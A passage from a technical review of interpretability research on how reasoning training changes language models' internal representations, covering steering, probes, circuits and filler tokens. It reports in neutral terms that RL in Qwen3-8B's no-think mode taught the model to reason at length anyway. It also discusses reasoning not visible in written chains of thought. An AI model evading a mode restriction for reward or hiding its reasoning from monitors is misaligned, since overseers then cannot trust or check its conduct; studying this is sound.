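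RLVR changed which steps the model represented as most alike, although the overall layout survived. Chan and colleagues suggest that RLVR grouped related reasoning steps together, but they did not test this. The embedding training did not reverse these local changes, but the embedding models still scored almost the same. The changes therefore made little difference to comparing documents, though they may matter for solving problems.

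The team next compared readouts, the directions along which a simple classifier can extract information. They trained a classifier to recognize a news article's topic from one model's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to the other's. The classifier transferred better after RLVR than after distillation. RLVR therefore kept information about news topics in roughly the same directions, but the test provides no evidence about mathematical information.

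Finally, the team tested whether each coordinate kept its role. They found the rotation that best mapped one model's vectors onto the other's and scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means each coordinate corresponds to exactly one coordinate in the other model. On the mathematical texts, distillation scored 0.108 and ProRL 0.161. On general knowledge questions, distillation scored 0.223 and ProRL 0.834.

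Chan and colleagues describe the rotation for ProRL as nearly one-to-one, but on mathematics it mixed coordinates almost as much as distillation did. The description better fits two small models with ordinary RLVR training, which scored 0.95 and 0.99 on the same texts. Mixing coordinates by rotation doesn't add or remove information, but the ProRL result shows that long reinforcement learning can reorganize a model's hidden states considerably in the field it trains on while leaving them mostly unchanged elsewhere.

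Distillation had to teach a pretrained model to reason at length, while ProRL started with a model that already did. Part of the difference between distillation and RLVR in these tests may reflect how much the model still had to learn at each stage.

### Which features become stronger

Comparing the overall geometry doesn't reveal what the changed parts of a hidden state represent. To find out, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on hidden states from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from 12 later checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO. They used the same autoencoder for every checkpoint because feature 500 in one autoencoder normally has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. It had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

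They defined the drift of a feature f as

Δ_f = (average activation after training) − (average activation before training)

The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, the second-to-last layer. About ten features accounted for most of the change in layer 27. The paper also lists a drift of 0.47 for a single feature in that layer, apparently on another scale, so the comparison between layers is more informative than the size of the numbers. The set of active features changed gradually, with about 28% turnover by the end.

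Du and colleagues interpreted each feature by looking at the tokens on which it was most active. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the borders of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks, and the beginnings of new steps. Those that weakened responded to connecting text and to the things and units mentioned in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

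These results suggest that the model had mainly learned how to format an answer. To check, the team measured both strict accuracy, which required the right answer in the format rewarded during training, and lenient accuracy, which accepted the right answer in any format. They then steered the original model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its hidden states in layer 27. The table gives the results in percent.

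| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original, steering strength 5 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Original, steering strength 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Original, steering strength 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At the best strength, steering matched reinforcement learning on all three measures. Steering in random directions did not have the same effect. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the share of answers in the required format. By this estimate, strict accuracy would have risen from about 2.5% to 14.7% if training had changed only the format, and to 16.4% if lenient accuracy had risen too. Formatting therefore accounts for nearly 90% of the estimated gain.

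The confidence intervals correspond to a test of only 120 problems, so the small differences in lenient accuracy could be chance. Steering shows that strengthening these features is enough to reproduce the short run's effect. But the model learned little mathematics in that run, so reproducing its effect does little to explain how a model goes from failing most AIME problems to solving them.

A longer run had more effect on reasoning. Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, because a falling learning rate had caused the earlier plateau. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% for the base model to 40.8% after this run, and 98.3% of answers used the required format. Formatting can't explain this gain, which suggests better reasoning, although the model solved only 13 more of the 120 test problems.

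The team also identified a small set of features that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with 34 from reinforcement learning.

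These features stayed active during a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. So the base model had the features but lacked whatever keeps them active in the right places. A fixed vector is a poor substitute because the computation has to depend on what the model has already written.

The autoencoder could easily have missed some features. Its reconstructions left about half of the variation in the hidden states unexplained. The team trained it on the last token of the prompt, so it may not represent features that appear only in the middle of a solution. A rare or weak new feature would also contribute little to the reconstruction, so an autoencoder with few active features would be unlikely to include it. The paper's abstract mentions a synthetic test of whether training can create new features, but the paper reports no results from it. The team found similar formatting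 features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but its tests of what the features cause in those models were inconclusive.

### A signal for backtracking that the base model ignores

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied how a model learns to abandon one approach and try another. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. GPT-4o marked the places where the distilled model backtracked in 300 of its solutions. The team then had both models read these solutions and computed, for each model,

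v = (mean hidden state shortly before backtracking) − (mean hidden state overall)

The most useful positions were about 8 to 13 tokens before the model changed course, usually near the beginning of the preceding sentence. The vectors from the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction.

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's hidden states, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector didn't cause this by directly making those words more likely. Adding either this vector or the distilled model's own vector to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore already represented something that precedes backtracking, and distillation trained the model to use it. Similarly, the models in Lepori and colleagues' work represented word grids but could not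 use them.

The base model formed this representation while reading solutions that the distilled model had written. It may only have recognized passages in which a writer is about to reconsider, which any good predictor of text should be able to do. The vector was also active in many places where no backtracking followed and inactive in some where it did, so Ward and colleagues regard it as only one part of the mechanism. They counted words rather than successful corrections. Their evidence comes from one distilled model, so it does not show that RLVR works the same way.

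### Steering a base model into reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues extended the idea from backtracking to a whole set of reasoning behaviors and tested whether a base model could solve more problems with them. They separate how to carry out a kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, from when to do so. Their method combines the two models:

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step.
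2. For each kind, the team trains a vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write at that point.
3. To solve a new problem, both models run side by side. As long as they agree on the next token, the base model writes it.
4. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the kind of step. The program adds the matching vector to the base model's hidden state, and the base model then chooses the token.

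The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500 for some of the nine model pairs. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of models trained from Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning alone.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
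| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

Steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gain across three mathematics tests for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. It recovered about 8% for the four distilled models, or 11% with QwQ-32B included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones.

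Control experiments confirm that the vectors matter. For the two Open-Reasoner-Zero models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering with random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than no steering.

The average combines different results for easy and hard problems. With the 32-billion-parameter model, steering recovered 94% of the gain on school word problems, but only 60% on MATH500, 14 points short of the full gain, and 49% on another set of competition problems. The rest of the gain could come from new ability, or from ability the model already had that a handful of vectors cannot bring out.

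The reasoning model also takes part in every solution. It processes the text so far and selects where to intervene and what kind of step comes next. Choosing when to check a result or try another case may require a good understanding of the problem, so success in this experiment may depend on the abilities of both models.

Steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens could in principle convey the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it cannot. A choice among 15 vectors can carry 3.9 bits, so 50 such choices could carry 195 bits, while naming one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers takes only 10. There is no sign that answers pass between the models in this way. But because the team trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices, the low number of steered tokens does not show that the base model did nearly all the reasoning.

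The low recovery for distilled models is also ambiguous. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable vectors even if the base model had the abilities. The distilled models imitate another model's style, so some of the disagreements the vectors had to resolve may have had little to do with reasoning.

### Attention heads that emerge during training

Park and colleagues argue, by contrast, that training produces new specialized parts. Each layer's attention component consists of several heads, which can draw different information from the earlier text. The team estimated how strongly each head and feed-forward component influenced the output and kept the most important connections, which they call a circuit. They then looked for "emergent" heads, those in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

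For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, the original circuit contained 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32 and imitation of written solutions added 34, while two GRPO runs added 19 and 20. Most of the heads added during imitation stayed in the circuit, whereas during GRPO heads entered and left it as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues interpret this turnover as a search for useful combinations of heads.

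Every head in the trained model already existed in the base model, so a head "emerges" when its estimated influence passes a threshold. The team also used different texts to find each model's circuits, with openings such as "We'll use Python to help us" for the base model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the trained model. Some heads may therefore have emerged because the text was different. Giving both models the same openings would separate the effect of the text from the effect of training.

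Park and colleagues tested whether the emergent heads matter by switching off 5 to 10 of them in two distilled models. For comparison, they switched off heads that appeared only in the base model's circuit. The scores are percentages.

| Distilled model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
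| 1.5B | From the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | From the base model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered all four test scores, but removing the other heads lowered two of them more. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. These results do not support the idea that the emergent heads are generally responsible for reasoning.

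Switching a head off completely can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the head's usual role. In a pilot test on AMC problems, the team instead replaced each head's output with its average. Doing this to either group of heads lowered the score from about 60% to about 50%, so the test showed no difference between the groups.

Other interventions raise similar doubts. Switching off about ten heads that had emerged during imitation reduced the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's scores to almost zero, which suggests that these heads were already essential before training. In the same model, the team adjusted heads that had emerged during GRPO on school word problems. Halving their output raised the MATH score from 56.0% to 63.0%, and increasing it by 30% raised the score to 60.2%. Both changes lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If a head performed a specific useful function, one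 would expect the two changes to have opposite effects.

The study's comparison within Qwen3-8B involves no difference in weights, because users can switch this model's long reasoning on and off. The model solved 80.0% of the AIME 2024 problems with long reasoning on and 30.0% with it off. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only when the model reasoned at length, and switching the reasoning off brought more heads into the circuit. The same network can therefore score 50 points higher when it writes a longer chain of thought, without any change in its weights or a separate set of reasoning heads.

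## Does a trained model understand a problem better before it writes?

Reasoning training might improve what a model has worked out by the time it finishes reading a problem, as well as what it then writes. Researchers have looked for this by using probes to extract answers from the initial representation and by making models answer without written steps.

### What probes find before writing

Zhang and colleagues compared seven related models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had only been pretrained, the latter on additional mathematical text. Two others were ordinary instruction-tuned models. The remaining three were reasoning models, two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained with GRPO.

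The questions came from Zebra puzzles, chains of 3 to 25 syllogisms, the MATH competition problems, and HaluEval, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning. A probe can only choose from a fixed set of answers, so each question had a true-or-false version and a multiple-choice version. One MATH item, for example, sets x to −2 and proposes 7 as the value of 2x² + 3x + 4. (The right value is 6.)

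The team added the proposed answer after each problem, between special markers. The model processed the problem and answer in one pass, and a classifier predicted the label from the final layer's hidden state at the last token. Training adjusted the classifier, the markers' input vectors and, within narrow limits, the other tokens' input vectors.

Such a probe might learn to solve the puzzles by itself. The control with random weights suggests that it mostly did not, except on the multiple-choice syllogisms. Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If the probe's adjustable numbers can hold P bits and it trains on N true-or-false questions with random labels, its expected training accuracy is at most

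1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

This limit is too loose to be conclusive. The classifier alone has about 7,000 weights. At one bit per weight and 20,000 training puzzles, the limit is 85%, which is higher than any of the pretrained model's scores on true-or-false Zebra puzzles. The random network is the better control, but it is also inconclusive, because a pretrained network turns text into useful features, and a probe might combine these into an answer that the model never computes itself.

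The table gives the probe accuracy of the pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, and the largest gain over it by any of the other six models, in percentage points.

| Task | Pretrained model, probe | Largest gain, probe | Largest gain, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, hard, true or false | 60.3 | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| Zebra, medium, true or false | 63.7 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Zebra, medium, multiple choice | 49.6 | 1.6 | 33.2 |
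| Syllogisms, hard, true or false | 92.4 | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| MATH, true or false | 64.9 | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| MATH, choice of two | 61.0 | 12.1 | 54.3 |
| HaluEval, choice of two | 60.8 | 4.2 | 32.2 |

In 13 of the 16 task versions, the largest probe gain was under 5 points. In four of these 13, the pretrained model's probe was already right every time, so it could not improve. In the Llama 3.1 family, the largest probe gain on any of seven tasks was 5.3 points, while written answers improved by 14 to 57 points.

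The 12-point gain on MATH may have little to do with reasoning training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is one of the six models, so the gain could come from its extra pretraining. All three reasoning models are based on that model, so comparing them with Qwen2.5-7B doesn't separate the effect of mathematical text from the effect of learning to reason. Zhang and colleagues report that some reasoning models' initial representations even became less informative on MATH and Zebra puzzles.

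A gain of 12 points would still matter. A model that had the answer to 22% of the problems and guessed on the rest would score 61% on a choice of two. To score 73%, it would need the answer to 46%. A model could also score well without having the answer. In the example above, all three terms are even, so a model could reject 7 without finding 6. The team created the wrong answers by rule, so a probe might learn to recognize some of them as altered.

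The gains in written answers seem inflated. Qwen2.5-7B gained 54 points on a two-choice task, so it must have started below 46%, which is worse than guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. The 32-point gain on factual questions probably has a similar cause. However, formatting problems in written answers cannot explain why the probe scores rose so little.

A more serious limitation is that the team looked only at the final layer, and at only one position. That layer prepares the next token, so training could have improved the middle layers, or the states at earlier tokens, without visibly changing the state the team examined.

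### How the picture changes during writing

Zhang and colleagues next gave each model the problem together with a growing portion of its own solution, up to 5,120 tokens, and trained new probes at each stage. Probe accuracy rose as the solution went on, both on the harder Zebra puzzles and on MATH. It rose most for the two distilled models, which also reached the highest final accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed on the factual questions.

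On the syllogisms, where the initial representation was already almost perfect, probe accuracy tended to fall during writing, most in the strong reasoning models. The team concludes that reasoning can damage a good initial judgement. The length of the text may also contribute, since thousands of tokens separate the premises from the last position in a long solution.

The initial representation was a poor guide to whether a model would answer correctly. For one of the distilled models, the probability that the probe gave to the right answer before the model wrote predicted success on the hardest true-or-false tasks with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.62 to 0.90 after it wrote. The probe's estimates before and after writing were only weakly related, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.29.

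Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because a probe that is right on about 60% of Zebra puzzles cannot predict much. Even if the link is weak, the initial representation may matter in other ways. For example, it may help the model choose a good first step without containing an answer.

To find out what causes the change during writing, Zhang and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B read solutions written by itself, the pretrained model and the distilled reasoning model. For comparison, it read a row of dots as long as its own solution, up to five repetitions of the problem, or reasoning about an unrelated decryption task. They chose three tasks on which the model's own writing had lowered probe accuracy, raised it, or made it fluctuate.

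The dots, repetitions and unrelated reasoning did not help. When the model read another model's solution, its probe accuracy changed more like the other model's than like its own usually did. In a two-dimensional map of hidden states for an easy Zebra task, its states overlapped more with the reasoning model's after it read that model's text. DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved even the pretrained model's representations, much as QwQ-32B's solutions had improved its base model's in the Blocksworld study.

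As in that study, most of the change seems to come from the text rather than the weights. But this does not show that the text improves the model's understanding of the problem. If a solution includes the statement that Alice lives in the first house, any model able to process the text will represent that fact afterwards. A test could cut off each solution before it first mentions the answer and measure how much of the rise remains.

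### Readable answers and usable ones

On the hard true-or-false syllogisms, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was right 92% of the time. The model's written answers were right at most 80% of the time, because another model scored 20 points higher. So on at least 12% of the questions, the probe extracted the right answer but the model did not write it.

A stricter test is to place a hidden state in the model and see what it answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 25 tasks. They had each model solve a question step by step and saved its hidden states from a layer close to the output. They then asked for just the answer and replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with one of the saved states. On average, 17% of the saved states made Llama answer correctly, compared with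 28% for Qwen.

For each question, they averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that had not, and turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in that direction. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for its full chains of thought. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for its full chains. The models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth of a full chain.

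These scores do not measure what the models knew before writing, because Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to decide which states had worked. If a model gets a true-or-false question wrong, any state that makes it give the opposite answer counts as a success, whatever that state represents. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task brought no improvement, so there was no general direction for answering that kind of question well.

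The experiment does show that the layers above the changed state can produce the right answer with at most a few written steps if that state is suitable. In one arithmetic problem, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after a full chain of reasoning, but after the rotation it wrote four short lines and reached the correct answer, 48. Reading the problem alone had not produced such a state, and the change came from states the model had formed while writing.

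### Answering with no written steps

Without any intervention, the two models' direct answers varied greatly between tasks, as these percentages show.

| Task | Llama, direct | Llama, chain of thought | Qwen, direct | Qwen, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 9 | 85 | 20 | 90 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 2 | 89 |
| Boolean expressions | 58 | 84 | 72 | 95 |
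| Everyday knowledge (StrategyQA) | 64 | 75 | 69 | 74 |
| Film recommendations | 63 | 53 | 66 | 60 |

When these two models answer without writing out steps, they do very poorly at arithmetic, but on questions that mainly require knowledge they do almost as well as they do with steps. Neither is a reasoning model, so the table does not show what reasoning training changes. A direct test would compare a model's answers without written steps before and after that training.

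Models often write out steps even when asked for only the final answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer, and on average 43% of the replies to GSM8K questions were longer than 16 tokens. Most of these long replies contained reasoning. To prevent this, the team wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped it after 16 more tokens. Average accuracy on GSM8K was then between 23% and 25%, however the team worded the request.

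The choice of method matters most for strong models. With its reasoning mode switched off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher on MATH-500 when asked to think step by step than when asked for a short answer, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one. A researcher who only asked for short answers would mistake much of the benefit of writing for understanding the model had before it wrote.

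Even 16 points is a small gain compared with those of the other models, so Qwen4-Max can solve many of these competition problems almost immediately. Among the 29 open models, those that did better without steps also tended to gain more from writing them. For each additional point of forced accuracy on MATH-500, the gain from a chain of thought was about 1.07 points larger. Models with good initial representations therefore also seem to make good use of writing, though both may reflect general ability.

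A similar problem affects comparisons of a model before and after training. Some models have a "no-think" mode that is supposed to skip long reasoning. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning in this mode raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 43%, but its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Its hidden states also moved 56% of the way towards those of its thinking mode. The model had learned to reason at length in no-think mode, so the improvement is not evidence that it understood the problems better before writing.

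In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) erased the finished chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had the models answer without them. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, and the largest drop leaves accuracy at 18% or less. The result was similar for models trained with GRPO, whether the rewards were correct or random, so these models still depended on their chains of thought after reinforcement learning.

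This test may underestimate reasoning models because they are trained to answer only after writing a long text. Answering immediately is less familiar to them than to instruction-tuned models, so they may do badly even if their initial representation is good. Because probes avoid this problem, the small probe gains and these results are more persuasive together than either would be alone.

Pretraining seems to matter more here. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a written chain of thought when their base models are better at predicting text.

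### Moving written steps into the weights

Reasoning training might still improve the initial representation, even though the gains so far are small. A model might practise a procedure in writing until it can carry it out in a single pass. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, use "internalization" to mean a change in a network's weights that lets it do in far fewer steps what used to take many.

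They studied this by training small transformers to keep a running total that wraps around to zero at a fixed number. If that number is 7, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 give the totals 3, 1 and 0. One group of models learned from the final total alone, and another from examples that included every intermediate total. A third group started with every intermediate total, and the researchers then removed these from the training examples one at a time, starting with the earliest.

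With 15 to 25 inputs, the models that saw only final totals failed to learn, while those that wrote every step succeeded. Gradually removing the written steps often produced models that gave the right total immediately on new sequences of the same kind. This sometimes worked even in models with a single layer, which cannot work through 25 steps in sequence. Wide models also did better than deep ones with the same number of parameters. The models had apparently replaced the written procedure with a parallel shortcut instead of repeating it layer by layer.

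The shortcut was less robust than the written procedure. On sequences whose inputs had unusual sums, models that wrote their steps remained almost as accurate as before, while models that had internalized them often failed. In two closely tracked runs, accuracy on these sequences fell as more written steps were removed. A model's initial representation can therefore improve on familiar problems while the model gets worse at unfamiliar ones.

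Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that internalization can succeed where direct training is unlikely to. The task is to learn a hidden parity. The input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at k hidden positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the input is 10110 and the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, the bits at those positions are all 1. The parity after each of these bits is 1, then 0, then 1, so the answer is 1.

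Learning this from answers alone is hard because a nearly correct guess at the positions scores no better than a bad one. A model that has found all but one of them still gives the right answer only half the time. With 12 hidden positions among 25, there are about 5.2 million possible sets.

The theorem concerns a simplified transformer with one layer. Its output at position i is

σ(Σ W_ij a_j), summed over all positions j up to i

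where a_j is the bit at position j, W_ij is a weight that the model learns, and σ is a fixed function that turns even whole numbers into 0 and odd ones into 1. At the last input bit, a weight of 1 for each hidden position and 0 for the others gives the answer in one pass. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model learns to write all k running parities. At the last input bit it has to produce the first parity, which depends on only one hidden position.
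2. The first parity disappears from the examples. At the same place, the model now has to produce the second parity, which requires just one more hidden position.
3. The process repeats until the model produces the final parity directly.

Each stage provides a useful signal because the model needs to find only one new position. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained model is correct on every input, and that training time grows only as a power of d.

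The proof simplifies the learning problem in several ways. The function σ already distinguishes odd from even, and the training program rounds the weights to whole numbers after each stage. The proof also needs the running parities to be supplied, and these reveal the hidden positions one by one. Learning directly, without those parities, is hard for training that adjusts weights gradually, but if the data had no errors, an ordinary algorithm could find the positions by solving a system of equations.

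RLVR includes no such schedule for removing steps, and it often makes solutions longer. But pressure to be brief can have a similar effect. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with an invented alphabet, a limit of 256 tokens led a model to merge several written steps into one. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that a schedule may be unnecessary. They trained models on a random mixture of examples with long, short and no working, and the models learned to give the total immediately, as long as each example indicated how long its answer would be. The models could still write out the full procedure when asked, and their accuracy fell less on unusual sequences when they did.

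Game-playing programs show how search can improve a system's initial assessment of a problem. Tsilivis and colleagues recount how AlphaGo Zero used a slow search through possible moves to improve on its network's suggestions, then trained the network to suggest the better moves without searching. The improved network made the next search stronger. If reasoning models learned from their own successful chains of thought in this way, better search would gradually improve their initial representations.

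A model's fixed number of layers limits which computations training can move into its weights. He and colleagues explain that, assuming again that TC0 and NC1 differ, no training could make a single pass better than guessing on long lists in a version of the cup problem that uses only half of the possible rearrangements. Their small transformers, trained without written steps, could follow such lists only up to a length that increased with the number of layers. Running totals and parities have no such limit, so the obstacle for them is finding the right weights.

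## Does the meaning of the written steps do the work?

Reasoning models lose most of their ability to solve hard problems when researchers erase their chains of thought, but this does not show why the chains help. Any token, whatever its meaning, gives the model another pass through its layers, and a long text might also help just by prompting the model to try again. If writing helps because it builds a better representation of the problem, meaningless or irrelevant text should help much less.

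### Dots in place of steps

Early commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from a row of dots between the question and the answer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to use such filler. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to determine whether any three of them add to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

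On lists of 12 strings, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing. On a second task, counting pairs of strings in a disguised list, it reached 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written steps.

Dots can help because attention can gather different information at each one, even though the tokens are identical. One dot can add up the first and second strings while another adds up the first and third. The next layer can then check whether some other string completes each pair. Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but the model can't feed their results back into its first layer, as it can with a written result. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots still cannot solve problems outside TC0, even if the number of dots grows as a power of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, dots cannot replace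 written steps for long lists in the cup problem.

The model also needed special training to use the dots. Half of its examples contained dots, and the other half contained written solutions that listed the sum of every pair, so that no step depended on an earlier one. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 strings was about 71%, no better than without dots. When later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, as they do in most reasoning, the model did not learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

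### Filler in current models

Many recent models benefit from filler without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested models on tasks such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, or solving a chain of equations with meaningless variable names. The table gives some accuracies from both studies, in percent.

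| Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mostly easy competition problems | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 53.2 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nested arithmetic | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chain of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Chain of equations | 18.4 | 36.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Chain of equations | 31 | 46 |

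How much filler helps depends heavily on the task and the model. DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its score on the equations, but its small gain on arithmetic could be chance. Filler badly disrupted Gemini 3 Pro, although repeating the problem ten times raised its score to 68.3%. Weaker models in Greenblatt's tests mostly gained little or nothing, which may be why dots did not help the 7-billion-parameter model in Zhang and colleagues' reading experiment. Brauer and colleagues prevented Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from reasoning in words. It gained about as much from filler as Kimi K2, whose developers had not used reinforcement learning to teach it long chains of thought.

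Written steps help far more than filler. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so filler improved its accuracy only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did. More filler would not have closed the gap, since accuracy peaked at 51.5% when the filler was the numbers up to 1,000 and slipped to 50.2% with the numbers up to 3,000.

To see what happens at the dots, Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden states there into token scores, a step the model itself performs only after its last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

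The model also used what it had stored at the dots. In pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts, the team replaced the keys and values at the dots for one question with those from the other. The other question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

On the equations, the intermediate values formed at the dots in the same order as when the model answered without filler, from lower layers to higher ones. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison comes from an averaged visualization of one task, but it fits the theory that dots only spread the computation of a single pass over more positions.

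Some of the gains from filler do not come from working on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still benefited when the filler could not attend to anything before it. The filler could not have held any calculation about the question, so it must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. The researchers also tried to teach this model to use filler through reinforcement learning and imitation, but neither produced a benefit that lasted at test time.

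### Learning from traces of the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models on text that looked like reasoning but belonged to a different problem, unlike filler, which has no content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path from a start to a goal in mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. They trained the models from scratch, so no earlier training could affect the result.

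The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always continues from the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) an estimate of the number still needed. Each time the algorithm adds a cell to its list or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and both numbers. The resulting trace is thousands of tokens long, and a program can check every line of it.

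One group of models learned from 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. Another learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but with the traces randomly shuffled between mazes. A third learned from the paths alone. The table gives the percentage of valid paths on four kinds of test maze. Wilson and DFS mazes have no loops, while the other two kinds can have them.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | DFS | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
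|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Exchanged | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer | Exchanged | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

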